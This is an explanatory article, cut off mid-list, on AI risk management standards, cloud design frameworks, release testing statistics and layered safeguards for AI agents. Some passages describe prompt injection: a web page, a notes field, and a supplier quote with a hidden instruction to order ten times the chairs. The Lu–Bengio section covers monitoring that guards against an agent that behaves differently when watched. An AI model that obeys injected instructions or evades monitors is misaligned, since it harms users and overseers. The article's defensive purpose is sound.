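# AI safety design and testing guidance, risk management standards, and the evidence that they change outcomes

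## What the guidance and the standards are

AI safety guidance and AI risk management standards explain how to build, test and oversee artificial intelligence systems so that they do less harm. Governments, international standards bodies, cloud computing companies and academic researchers publish them, and most are voluntary. The best-known American example is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, released in January 2023. Its main international counterpart is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023.

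The contents of these documents are much clearer than whether following them makes AI systems safer, partly because people use the word "standard" for very different things. Some of the documents are advice to engineers, some are rules for running an organisation, and a few are pass-or-fail requirements for products.

### Advice, management standards and product requirements

Design and testing guidance is advice on how to build an AI system and how to check it for safety before and after release. For example, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026, sets out draft practices for testing language models against benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A more general NIST draft from August, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for designing an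 assessment to suit a particular organisation. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organisation starts with the questions it wants answered, then puts the system through "events" that yield data on them. Following such guidance should help an engineer design a better test, but the organisation usually still has to decide what result is good enough.

A risk management standard covers who in the organisation answers for which decisions, how staff identify and assess risks, how much risk the management will accept, and what everyone writes down. arc42's *NIST AI RMF*, a reference page for software architects, contrasts the AI RMF with a prescriptive standard because NIST defined a process for managing risk and left the choice of measures to each organisation.

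A product requirement is a condition on the system itself, with a test that the system passes or fails. For example, transcription software might be required to get no more than 5 words in 100 wrong on a particular set of recordings. A product requirement is a release criterion if the organisation refuses to put the system into use until it meets the requirement.

Assessing how an organisation manages risk is different from testing its product. A company can run its risk process well and still release a dangerous system because its managers understood the danger and accepted it, while a careless company can release a system that happens to pass every test. The meaning of a vendor's "certified AI" claim therefore depends on whether the auditor examined the product or the organisation.

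### The AI Risk Management Framework

Congress directed NIST to write the AI RMF in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). NIST requested public input in July 2021 and held a first workshop that October, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021). Two more workshops and two public drafts followed before the release on 26 January 2023. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed, according to *AI Risk Management Framework*, the overview on NIST's AI resource site. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not enforce it or certify anyone against it, though laws and contracts can require organisations to follow it.

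The core of the framework has four functions. Each function is divided into categories and then subcategories, and each subcategory briefly describes something the organisation should have in place.

| Function | What the organisation does | Categories | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, responsibilities and training for all its AI work | 6 | 19 |
| Map | Works out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong | 5 | 18 |
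| Measure | Tests the system and tracks its risks, before and after release | 4 | 22 |
| Manage | Decides whether to go ahead, which risks to treat, and how | 4 | 13 |

NIST (2023) expects most users to set up Govern first, then start on Map and continue to Measure or Manage, going back and forth between the functions as they learn more. An organisation may choose only the subcategories that suit it, and NIST stresses that the actions are not a checklist. The framework also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Such a system does its job accurately and consistently, does not endanger people, property or the environment, and withstands attacks and unexpected conditions. The people responsible for it are open about it and answer for what it does, and users can understand how it reaches its results. It also protects privacy and treats people fairly, which includes managing harmful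 bias. These aims can conflict. For example, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy when data are scarce, and NIST acknowledges that measuring such a tradeoff does not settle how to resolve it.

For example, in MEASURE 2.6, the subcategory on safety, NIST asks the organisation to evaluate the system regularly against the safety risks identified under Map. Before deployment, the organisation should demonstrate that the system is safe, that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance, and that the system can fail safely, particularly when operating outside the limits of its knowledge. Safety metrics should cover reliability, robustness, real-time monitoring and the speed of response to failures.

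Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to sort patients' messages into urgent and routine. Applied to this invented case, the steps look roughly like this:

1. Under Map, staff write down the system's purpose, the messages it cannot judge (say, those in languages that the developer never tested), and how likely and how harmful it would be to file an urgent message as routine. They also record a tolerance: fewer than 1 urgent message in 1,000 misfiled.
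2. Under MEASURE 2.6, they test the system on past messages that doctors have already sorted. The test has to be large. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ urgent messages would be $0.999^n$, which falls to about 5% at $n = 3{,}000$. So a clean run on 3,000 urgent messages supports the claim at the usual 95% level, and a clean run on 300 does not come close.
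3. They send in messages in an untested language and check that the system passes them to a nurse instead of guessing. After launch, nurses re-read a weekly sample, and staff time how long it takes to switch the system off.
4. Under Manage, someone with the authority to do so decides whether to go ahead, and staff record the risk that remains.

The hospital chose the figure of 1 in 1,000 itself, since NIST leaves both the metrics and their thresholds to human judgement. Another hospital could tolerate 1 misfiled message in 50, test carefully against that number, and truthfully report that it had done what MEASURE 2.6 describes. The subcategory becomes a product requirement only when somebody adds a number and a test, so two organisations that both "follow the AI RMF" may set very different requirements.

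### The Generative AI Profile

A profile applies the framework to a particular setting or technology. The Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) covers systems that produce text, images, code and similar content. NIST released it on 26 July 2024 to help organisations identify the risks specific to these systems and choose actions to address them (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework*).

The profile adds a list of twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and a long set of suggested actions, which NIST files under the framework's existing subcategories. The risks include confabulation (confident false statements), easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and problems that enter through components from other suppliers. Under MEASURE 2.6, for example, the profile suggests re-evaluating the safety features of models that an organisation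 has fine-tuned (trained further for its own purposes) and regularly testing for ways around a system's safety measures. These suggestions are much closer to design and testing guidance than the parent framework is, but the organisation still has to decide what result would be bad enough to stop a release.

### Where the revision stands

On 23 July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the AI RMF. The instruction most obviously applies to GOVERN 3, which covers diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce. MEASURE 2.6 mentions none of the three subjects, and NIST could make the changes without altering most of the testing provisions.

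In mid-2026 NIST was still offering version 1.0 of the AI RMF for download, with a notice that a revision was under way. NIST's own pages do not support reports on some websites that it has already published a "version 2.0". Its *Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) SI Program* page, updated on 30 September 2026, includes news of a testing framework but not of a new AI RMF. Studies of the AI RMF's effects so far have therefore examined version 1.0, with or without the 2024 profile.

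NIST has also started on a profile for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Sheh and Stanley (2026) set out the plan in *Concept Note* on 7 April. Operators often need deterministic behaviour (the same input always gives the same result) and equipment that fails safely, and they often have to fit new software to old machinery. The profile would point them to suitable risk management practices and help them communicate their requirements in a form that developers and suppliers can act on. It does not exist yet. On the accompanying web page, also titled *Concept Note*, NIST invites people to join a "community of interest" that will comment as the agency writes the profile.

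The newer documents are mostly about testing. The TEVV-Athlon draft came out in August, and NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a request for comments on another draft, on 24 November. "Uplift" is the extra ability people gain by using a system. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now, as Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?*. A NIST document about "SI" may concern ordinary AI systems.

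### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, which means it sets requirements for an organisation's policies, roles and processes, as ISO 9001 does for quality and ISO/IEC 27001 does for information security. An organisation that adopts it decides which of its activities the management system will cover, writes an AI policy, assesses the risks of its AI systems and their effects on individuals and society, and chooses controls. It compares those controls with a reference list in an annex and must justify leaving out any on the list. It then audits itself, reviews the results and corrects what went wrong. An independent certification body can check all this and issue a certificate. NIST offers no equivalent for the AI RMF. The certificate covers the management system within the scope the organisation chose. It is not evidence that any particular model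 passed a safety test, and a narrow scope can leave out the products a customer cares about.

ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, is guidance on managing risks specific to AI. It adapts ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, whose steps are to establish the context, to identify, analyse, evaluate and treat the risks, and to keep monitoring and recording. Its annexes list common objectives and sources of risk for AI systems and relate the steps to stages in a system's life. Auditors cannot certify an organisation against it because it contains recommendations, not requirements. An organisation working towards an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might use it for the risk assessment that certification requires. Neither document gives much help with designing tests, and ISO and IEC have separate standards for AI testing. In 2025 NIST published an outline for a general testing standard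 that would be compatible with them.

### Terms

Verification means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets its specification. Validation means confirming that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use, a definition NIST takes from ISO 9000. If the specification for the hospital's system requires that every message containing "chest pain" reach a nurse, engineers can verify that each one does. The system may still fail validation, because a patient having a heart attack may write "a tight feeling under my ribs" instead. Usage is not fully settled, and NIST's August 2026 draft asked for public input on how to define both words.

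A control is a specific technical or organisational measure to reduce a risk. A technical control built into or around an AI system, such as an output filter, is a safeguard. The term "control" comes from older fields such as computer security. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) is a large catalogue of controls from that field. It distinguishes a control's functionality, which is the strength of the protection it provides, from assurance, which is the confidence one can have in that protection. For example, a filter that nobody has ever attacked may provide strong protection, but with little assurance.

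An output is what following a document produces, such as a policy or a test report. An outcome is what then happens to people and systems, such as fewer patients waiting hours with a heart attack. NIST uses "outcome" more loosely in the AI RMF. Many of the "outcomes" in its subcategories are states of the organisation, such as clear and documented responsibilities (GOVERN 2.1), and in the stricter usage these are outputs. A hospital could achieve every one of them without any patient being better off. (Engineers also call the text or prediction that an AI system generates its "output"; "model output" is the clearer phrase for that.)

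### From a document to less harm

For a written document to reduce harm, several things have to happen in turn:

- **Adoption.** An organisation takes the document up and gives people the time and authority to follow it.
- **Changed design.** Those people alter the system or its controls in a way that they otherwise would not have.
- **Changed behaviour.** The alteration makes a difference to what the system does in real use.
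- **Less harm.** The new behaviour leads to fewer or milder injuries, losses or other damage.

The chain can fail at any step. The hospital might adopt the AI RMF and write the policies, but buy the same system it would have bought anyway. It might add a filter for dangerous phrases that real patients seldom use. Or the system might misfile fewer messages, but the nurses might come to trust it and stop looking for the ones it still misfiles.

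Losses at each step also multiply. If half of all hospitals adopted the document, a third of those changed a design because of it, and half of those changes affected the system's behaviour, only one hospital in twelve would have a system that behaved differently. These numbers are made up, but they show how the overall effect can be small even when one step goes well.

Different kinds of evidence cover different steps between what a document recommends and its effect on harm. Comparing the documents' texts shows what an adopter would have to do, but not whether anyone does it. Company reports and audits mainly provide evidence of adoption and outputs. Experiments on developers can show whether advice changes what they build, and experiments on safeguards can show whether a design change alters a system's behaviour, at least under test conditions. Incident records and injury data cover harm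 itself, but to calculate a rate, researchers also need the exposure, which is the amount of use, such as miles driven or requests handled. Even a falling rate doesn't show which document, if any, caused the decline.

Comparing organisations that adopt a standard with those that do not can cover the whole chain at once. The comparison depends on a good estimate of what would have happened to the adopters without the standard, and careful organisations may be more likely to adopt one and safer to begin with. A finding of no effect also gives little indication of which link failed.

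## What architectural frameworks ask designers and testers to do

An architectural framework is a set of principles, questions and practices that system architects use to design and review systems. Its main readers are the engineers who choose the model, the data and the filters, so it can change a design fairly directly. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft, which rent out the computing services that many AI systems run on, publish such frameworks for their customers. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, which advises the federal government on its IT, publishes a similar document for government agencies and calls it a technical standard.

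The three overlap a lot. Under each, a team writes down what its system is for, works out whom it could harm, tests it, and monitors it after release. They differ in what counts as a safety problem, who makes the final decision on readiness, and how much a team may skip.

### The AWS Responsible AI Lens

AWS (2025) announced the Responsible AI Lens on 18 November 2025, along with updates to its machine learning and generative AI lenses. A lens supplements the Well-Architected Framework, the company's general guidance on cloud design, for a particular kind of system. A team can load the Responsible AI Lens into an AWS review tool and work through its questions.

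AWS's *Responsible AI Lens* (2025) divides responsible AI into ten dimensions, each defined in a single line: controllability, privacy, security, safety, veracity, robustness, fairness, explainability, transparency and governance. For example, veracity means factually correct output, and robustness means correct output for both expected and unexpected inputs.

The practical content is divided into eight focus areas, which roughly follow the life of a project. *Announcing the AWS Well-Architected Responsible AI Lens*, a company announcement reposted by HKU SPACE, lists the first five as describing the use case, assessing benefits and risks, defining release criteria, designing datasets and designing the system. Later questions deal with the release itself. The order is sensible because setting release criteria before building the system helps stop a team from quietly fitting them to whatever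 the system achieves. But AWS does not expect teams to work through the areas in sequence, and a team can change its criteria later.

Each focus area contains questions, and each question comes with several best practices. AWS labels every practice "high risk" or "medium risk" based on how much ignoring it could endanger the reader's own project or business. The label does not estimate harm to the public.

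AWS tells readers to treat all of this as "considerations, not recommendations or requirements", and not to use the lens as a compliance checklist. Builders decide which questions apply. The lens is for teams with a specific use in mind, so it does not cover the design of foundation models (general-purpose models that other developers build on). AWS also considers it inappropriate for problems that a team could solve without machine learning. AWS warns that teams will need to do further research, for example to find the best metrics for their release criteria. A team that follows the lens closely should end up with release criteria, but it has to choose the numbers in them itself.

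Customers are free to ignore every practice in the lens, but AWS's policy for users of its AI services is firmer. It requires customers who use the services to make "consequential decisions", such as those about medical diagnosis, hiring, lending and access to housing, to evaluate the risks and put in place human oversight, testing and other safeguards appropriate to the use.

### Microsoft's guidance for Azure

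*Responsible AI in Azure workloads* is part of Microsoft's own Well-Architected Framework for Azure, its cloud service. A "workload" is an application together with the resources it runs on. Microsoft says more than AWS about who should do what. A research team looks for risks, drawing on laws, industry standards and known methods of attack. A policy team turns the findings into rules for the particular workload, and an engineering team implements the rules and tests whether the system follows them. The workload team is accountable for its own documented practices and must record any intentional deviation.

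Most of the concrete safety advice is about checking content. Microsoft calls these checks essential for every AI system and wants them on both the user's request and the system's response, in images as well as text. It notes that a single request can trigger several calls to a model and that checking every call can be costly and unnecessary, so it suggests putting the checks in one place, such as a gateway that all requests pass through. This saves money, but content can also enter the system after the gateway. If the system fetches a web page partway through a task and the page contains hidden instructions, a check on the user's original request will not catch them. Most of the services Microsoft recommends for these checks are its own products.

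Microsoft suggests that improving a model's accuracy can reduce harms from unfairness, although it adds that accuracy doesn't cover every safety consideration. But overall accuracy can rise while results for a smaller group get worse. Suppose 90% of users belong to group A and 10% to group B, and a model is right 90% of the time for both. An update raises accuracy to 95% for group A and lowers it to 80% for group B. Overall accuracy rises to 93.5%, but the error rate for group B doubles. A team that tracked only overall accuracy would report an improvement, so it needs separate figures for each group.

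AI agents take actions as well as answer questions, and Microsoft scales the safeguards to what each agent can do. An agent that only reads data needs access controls and a log. One that can also change data, such as a customer's booking, needs thorough authorisation and transaction monitoring. For fully autonomous agents, Microsoft adds oversight that runs independently of the agent, including automatic controls that can halt it and a way for people to override its decisions at any point. Agents should also pause for human approval before high-impact actions.

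### The Australian technical standard

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* is longer and firmer than either company's guidance. It contains 42 statements of what to do. Some apply throughout a system's life, and the rest each apply to one of eight stages: design, data, train, evaluate, integrate, deploy, monitor and decommission. The statements are broken down into 148 numbered criteria, 90 required and 58 recommended.

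An agency must satisfy the required criteria to meet the standard, but at the standard's release in July 2025 the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) only "encouraged" agencies to begin applying it. The explanatory notes under each criterion, which contain most of the detail, are not mandatory unless stated otherwise.

| Stage | Required | Recommended | Some of what is only recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
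| Design | 13 | 4 | Involving users; re-checking the success metrics |
| Evaluate | 15 | 4 | Attacking the system to find weaknesses; testing again after changes |
| Deploy | 3 | 8 | A realistic rehearsal environment; returning to the last stable version after a failure |
| Monitor | 14 | 4 | Monitoring tools; thresholds for alerts |

In the design stage, an agency must define the problem, compare AI with non-AI alternatives, and decide which situations need a person. Some outputs may need a supervisor's approval, and in other cases the system should hand over control entirely. People who supervise a machine can become disengaged, so the notes suggest designing the system to attract the operator's attention when that is likely.

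Two design criteria deal with safety directly. The first requires the agency to analyse possible harms. The notes suggest using standards from functional safety, an engineering field concerned with failures in equipment such as brakes and industrial machinery. The second requires the agency to build in ways to prevent and detect those harms, and to intervene. Prevention can mean removing the source of a harm from the design. Detection includes filtering inputs and outputs and monitoring for faults. Intervention includes warnings, automatic recovery to a safe state and manual override.

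The agency must also choose its metrics at this stage. According to the notes, relying on a single metric can create false confidence. The team should consider which kind of mistake would be worse. A security system that misses a cyberattack does different damage from one that locks out a legitimate user, and reducing one error often increases the other. When the agency later builds or adapts the model, it must set criteria for assessing it. The notes say these should address the tolerance for error and the error rates of people doing similar work.

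The evaluation stage centres on "formal testing", in which the agency fixes a version of the system and uses the results to decide whether to deploy it. Testers must guard against bias in their own process. The notes suggest that they keep test data separate from development data and have some independence from the developers. A model can do well on examples it has effectively already seen, and developers tend to test for the problems they thought of.

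Unlike most ordinary software, many AI systems can give different answers to the same input, so a single run may not show whether a system passes a test. The Digital Transformation Agency suggests repeating a test and setting a threshold, or comparing the system with a reference such as the manual process it would replace. Where no single answer is correct, testers can use metamorphic testing, in which they change the input in a known way and check that the output changes (or stays the same) as it should. For example, changing a letter's sender from "Ms Smith" to "Ms Nguyen" should not change the meaning of its summary.

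Agencies must test safety measures with incorrect or harmful inputs and deliberately introduced faults, and run the system for long periods and under extreme conditions. They must also test it with a variety of real users. Red teaming, in which testers actively try to break the system's protections, is recommended but not required. Making it optional seems strange for a public chatbot, because some members of the public will certainly try to break its protections, but is easier to defend for an internal tool that sorts invoices.

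Before deployment, an agency must roll the system out in phases and carry out a "readiness verification", which includes all the tests and covers the code, model and data together. The notes also list approvals and a record of the reasons for deploying. After deployment, the agency must test the system periodically and monitor, among other things, safety, security, reliability, drift (a gradual change in inputs or performance) and how well people and the system work together. The notes on unintended consequences include checking for missing data, such as data from a demographic group that never uses the service. All of this monitoring is required, but monitoring tools and alert thresholds are only recommended, so an agency could collect a lot of data without having decided which results call for action.

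The duties also depend on who built the system. If an agency buys a system that a vendor largely built and manages, the evaluation criteria apply only conditionally, and the agency may need an agreement with the vendor to carry them out, but it remains accountable for meeting the standard. An agency that fine-tunes a vendor's model takes over the vendor's responsibility for applying the standard.

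### The 2026 addendum on agents

The Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2026) announced its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* on 4 June 2026. The addendum adds eight statements, AGT.1 to AGT.8, and extends an existing one on shutting systems down. Its status is ambiguous because the DTA calls it "best practice guidance" but expects agencies that use AI agents to apply it, and writes many of its criteria with the word "must".

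An agent can do harm through a chain of actions that nobody approved one by one, and much of the addendum is about keeping a person accountable for the whole chain. Agencies must assign human accountability for an agent's decisions, even when it acts autonomously over many steps. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, they can choose between having a person "in the loop", who typically approves actions before they happen, and "on the loop", who watches and steps in when necessary. A person on the loop can stop an agent that is deleting records, but probably not before it has deleted some. The notes also call for ways to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

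On design, the Digital Transformation Agency wants each agent to have its own identity and access only to the information and tools it needs. Agencies must also build in fail-safes, and the notes include minimum technical requirements for kill switches. Under the section on data, an agency must not go beyond early design or experiments until it has confirmed that the quality, governance and security of its data are fit for the agent's level of autonomy. These documents rarely set such conditions for moving to the next stage.

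The Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to test how agents interact with tools, their surroundings and stored memory, for example whether an agent picks the right tool and passes it the right values. A test of the final answer alone would miss an agent that answered correctly after reading files it should not have opened. In operation, agencies must monitor whether agents stay within their permitted scope and whether their behaviour drifts from their assigned goals. The Digital Transformation Agency gives the example of an agent that is not allowed to delete emails, audit logs or datasets. It also recommends a "control tower", a central layer from which staff can see which agents are running, what they cost and what risks they pose.

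The Australian addendum and Microsoft's guidance mostly agree. Both call for narrow permissions, logs, human approval for serious actions and a way to stop the agent. Only Microsoft's guidance has a simple scale that matches the safeguards to the kind of agent, but the addendum is much more thorough about what to test.

### Safety, readiness and discretion

The three frameworks use the word "safety" differently. AWS defines it as blocking harmful output and misuse, and Microsoft's advice is mainly about filtering content and restraining agents. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency uses a definition from a software engineering standard, the expectation that a system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. If a system wrongly tells a home buyer that the wiring is new, a filter for harmful content would not catch the error, because the wording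 is inoffensive. AWS would class the mistake as a failure of veracity, while under the Australian definition it would be a safety failure if the old wiring could start a fire. AWS covers both safety and veracity, so a careful team could find the problem under either framework, but a manager who asks only for the "safety results" might learn of it only under the Australian one.

The three frameworks also give the release decision to different people. In the AWS lens, *Address unmet release criteria* recommends assigning each unmet criterion to a strategy, documenting the remaining limitations, and having stakeholders reassess whether business objectives still support the release given the residual risks. A failed test therefore starts a discussion and does not block the release. Microsoft wants a governance council to approve the design, which gives some power to people outside the project.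 But a sound design can still produce a bad system, so approving the design is not equivalent to approving test results. In Australia, the agency decides based on formal testing and the readiness check, and it stays accountable even if a supplier built the system.

There are reasonable arguments for leaving so much to the team. A framework that covers both song recommendations and welfare payments cannot sensibly set one error rate for everything, and a rigid rule may keep a useful system out of service over a trivial failure. But the people who set the threshold often want the release to happen and may be under deadline pressure. The Australian approach partly addresses this by making certain kinds of test compulsory, so a team cannot decide that negative testing is irrelevant and still claim to meet the standard. Like the AI RMF, though, none of the three sets a pass mark, so a team could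 meet every required Australian criterion with a threshold that is far too loose.

### A tool that writes property descriptions

AWS introduces its lens with the example of a tool that writes descriptions of condominiums for sale from private and public data. The company asks whether the text is equally welcoming to buyers from every demographic group, whether it describes the property's features accurately, and whether it reveals private details about owners or past occupants. AWS also asks whether the uploaded photos are free of unsafe content and whether generated images are accurate and watermarked. A team still has to turn these questions into tests. The continuation of this example below, including every threshold, is invented.

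The team first states that the tool drafts property descriptions for estate agents, who check them before publication, and that it doesn't set prices or decide who may view a property. The team also considers a simple template with blanks for room count, floor area and year of construction, which wouldn't invent features such as a balcony. If the agents would be just as happy with the template, the project should probably end here, and both AWS and the Australian standard would support that decision.

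If the project goes ahead, the team writes release criteria for the five risks.

| Risk | Release criterion | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions features the property lacks | Fewer than 1 description in 100 | Reviewers compare descriptions of 300 new properties with the records |
| The text reveals private details | Fewer than 1 description in 1,000 | Testers plant fake names and phone numbers in 3,000 files and search the results |
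| The text is less welcoming to some buyers | Average ratings of paired descriptions differ by less than 0.2 on a 5-point scale | Testers change one detail, such as a nearby church to a mosque, and readers rate both versions |
| Uploaded photos are unsafe | The filter stops 99% of unsafe photos and blocks under 1% of ordinary ones | Testers run the filter on labelled photos of both kinds |
| Generated images mislead buyers | Every image has a watermark, and fewer than 1 in 100 shows a feature the property lacks | Software checks every watermark; reviewers compare 300 images with photos |

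The criteria conflict with one another. The team could prevent most privacy leaks by hiding the owner's notes from the tool, but the notes may be the only place that mentions the new roof. AWS's *RAIRC04-BP02 Consider trade-offs between release criteria* suggests mapping such conflicts in a matrix, setting limits for each competing metric, and recording the final thresholds and the reasons for them. AWS lists two clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 as related reading. A reviewer can later use the record to see whether the team raised its tolerance for invented features before or after it saw the test results, though the record doesn't ensure that the team chose correctly.

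### What 300 clean tests show

If the reviewers check 300 descriptions and find no invented features, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As in the calculation for the hospital's urgent messages, $(1-p)^{300}$ falls to 5% when the failure rate $p$ is just under 1%. For other sample sizes, the team can use the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about $3/n$ after $n$ tests without a failure.

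If agents use the tool 100,000 times a week, a limit of 1% still allows for up to about 1,000 descriptions a week that mention something the property doesn't have, though the true number could be far lower or even zero. To support a limit of 10 a week, the team would need about 30,000 tests without a failure. At five minutes each, 300 checks take a reviewer 25 hours and 30,000 take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Teams therefore rarely demonstrate very low failure rates by testing alone, and it makes sense to have other safeguards, such as the agent who reads each draft.

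A zero-failure test can also reject good systems. A tool that fails once in 200 descriptions meets the 1% criterion, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 tests without a failure. Repeating the test with new samples makes it easier to pass. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the chance of a clean run is about 5% on each attempt, but the chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts is about 40%. The team should therefore fix the number of tests and attempts in advance. It can also allow for some failures by running more tests. With about 475 tests, one failure still supports a limit of 1%.

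All of this assumes the tests are independent. If the 300 flats come from only ten buildings, and the tool tends to get all the flats in a building right or all of them wrong, the team has effectively run about ten tests. Ten tests with no failures support a limit of only 26%. Similarly, running the same flat 30 times shows how consistent the tool is on that flat but very little about the others.

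The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is probably the weaker assumption in practice. Suppose the team tests only modern flats with complete digital records, but one listing in ten is for an older building with badly scanned papers. If the tool invents a feature in 20% of those, its overall failure rate is 2%, or 2,000 descriptions a week, even if it makes no mistakes on modern flats. More tests from the same source would not reveal this, and would make the team more confident in a failure rate that holds only for modern flats. A random sample of recent real listings is better, with extra tests for rare cases that could do serious harm.

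People who try to make the system fail break the assumption more thoroughly. For example, a seller may discover that typing an instruction into the notes field makes the tool describe a basement as "sunny". This might happen in one in a million ordinary listings but in every listing that this seller submits. The team can learn almost nothing about this risk from random sampling, so it also needs red teaming, even though the Australian standard only recommends it.

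Suppose the reviewers had found two invented features in the 300. The upper limit would be about 2%, and the team would have missed its criterion. Under the AWS approach, the team could fix the tool, restrict it to modern flats, or make agents confirm each listed feature. It could also release the tool unchanged if it documented the limitation and the stakeholders agreed. If the team fixes the tool, it needs a fresh sample, because engineers who have studied the two failures can repair those cases without improving anything else.

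After release, the team could pick 300 published descriptions at random each week and check them against the records, which removes most of the doubt about whether the tests resemble real use. The team also needs to decide what result should trigger an alert. If the failure rate is 1%, a weekly sample will contain three failures on average, and seven or more about 3% of the time. If the rate rises to 3%, perhaps because the supplier has updated the model automatically, seven or more failures will turn up in about 80% of weeks. An alert at seven would catch most such changes within a week or two, with one or two false alarms a year. The Australian standard recommends but does not require a threshold like this and a mechanism for going back to the previous version when an alert turns out to be real.

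## The theoretical case for several layers of protection

Testing can rarely show that a single safeguard is reliable enough, so researchers who design safe AI systems assume that every safeguard will sometimes fail. They put safeguards at several points in the system, so that a harmful request or action has to get past all of them.

Engineers call the use of several layers of protection "defence in depth". The usual picture is the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes, and an accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which the UK government commissioned from an international group of experts, suggested "multiple independent and overlapping layers of defence" for general-purpose AI. Much of the argument depends on the layers being independent.

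### A reference architecture for AI agents

Shamsujjoha, Lu and colleagues at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reviewed 32 studies and then drew up a reference architecture for AI agents in *Swiss Cheese Model for AI Safety* (2024). A reference architecture is a general plan of a system's components and how they connect, which engineers adapt to particular systems.

Their design has four parts. The external environment is everything the agent deals with, including users, tools, other agents and stores of information. The agent gathers context, reasons, makes a plan and carries it out, and keeps a memory of earlier work. Safeguards, called guardrails, apply throughout this process. An infrastructure called AgentOps records what the agent did and which safeguards applied, with the time and the model version. This data can also activate further safeguards.

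Shamsujjoha and colleagues classify safeguards by the quality they protect (such as privacy, security or fairness), the stage at which they apply (the user's prompt, an intermediate result or the final result), and what they apply to (such as the agent's goals, memory, plans or tools). They also list 13 actions that a safeguard can take, including blocking, modifying, retrying and asking a person.

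Suppose a company's agent buys office furniture, and a supplier hides an instruction in a price quote telling the agent to order ten times as many chairs. A safeguard on incoming information might remove the instruction. If it doesn't, a check on the agent's plan might detect that the plan orders 120 chairs when the user asked for 12. If that fails too, the purchasing tool might send any large order to a person for approval.

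The three safeguards in this invented case back one another up, but many in the architecture would not. A privacy filter on the user's prompt, for example, would not stop an order for too many chairs. A system could have twenty safeguards but only one that would catch a given kind of harm, so the total number is a poor measure of how well the system is protected.

Shamsujjoha and colleagues argue that different layers have gaps in different places, so one layer often covers another's gaps. Whether that is true depends on the safeguards actually built. Their paper leaves operational validation of the architecture out of scope.

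### Lu and Bengio's assurance architecture

Qinghua Lu, who co-wrote the reference architecture, later worked with Yoshua Bengio on a design that relies more on components outside the agent's control. Lu and Bengio (2026) published it in *AI Safety* in September, in response to incidents in which agents broke into real systems. In this design, people set the agent's goals, the limits on what it may do, the acceptable level of risk and the decisions that need human approval. The other components work roughly as follows, with the furniture order as an invented example.

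| Component | What it does | In the furniture example |
|---|---|---|
| Context assembly | Gathers the goals, limits and operating conditions | Collects the request for 12 chairs, the budget and the list of approved suppliers |
| Scaffold | Makes plans and proposes actions | Proposes an order for 120 chairs |
| Supervisory model | Estimates the likely consequences of an action | Predicts that the order will exceed the budget |
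| Independent verifiers | Check facts such as authorisation and the identity of the target | Confirm the supplier's identity but find no authorisation for 120 chairs |
| Harness | Controls tools, information, permissions and network access, and allows or stops actions | Holds the order and asks a person |
| One-way monitoring | Observes a copy of the agent's activity | Alerts security staff that the quantity changed after the agent read the quotation |
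| Evidence infrastructure | Connects records of actions, decisions and outcomes | Lets an auditor trace the order back to the quotation |

The harness can stop an action whatever the agent's reasons for proposing it. If the agent has no permission to spend more than €5,000, a clever argument for spending more should make no difference. But the agent needs some permissions to do useful work, and it can do harm within them. The supervisory model and the verifiers are there to check the actions that the harness allows.

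For the supervisory model, Lu and Bengio favour Scientist AI, a system designed to predict without pursuing goals of its own. Training does not reward it for the effects its predictions have on the world, which is meant to remove any incentive to manipulate people. Its training data also separate claims from facts. If a company states that its product is safe, the data record that the company said so and leave open whether it is true. This supervisor might fail in different circumstances from the agent it supervises, whereas a second copy of the agent would probably share its weaknesses. The supervisor could still make bad predictions, and people have to decide how high a predicted risk must be to block an action.

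The monitor receives a copy of the agent's activity through a one-way channel and does not query the agent or write to any storage the agent can read. Lu and Bengio want this separation because a capable agent might notice the monitor and behave differently. The drawback is that the monitor cannot intervene directly; it reports to a person or a separate control mechanism, and a fast agent may finish before either responds.

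Lu and Bengio describe the controls around the supervisory model as "heterogeneous and partially independent", a more cautious claim than full independence. They do not estimate how often the whole arrangement would fail.

### Turning a governance rule into a technical check

Neither architecture specifies which rules the harness should enforce, and nor do standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, points out that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent runs without meaningful technical limits. In April he proposed a five-step method for turning a framework's requirements into such limits.

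1. Extract the objective from the standard or company policy, for example that purchases must be authorised and auditable.
2. Rewrite it as a specific control with seven elements, $\langle a, x, r, \phi, \delta, \epsilon, o \rangle$. These are who acts, what kind of action it is, what it affects, under what condition, what the control decides, what evidence it leaves, and who is accountable for it.
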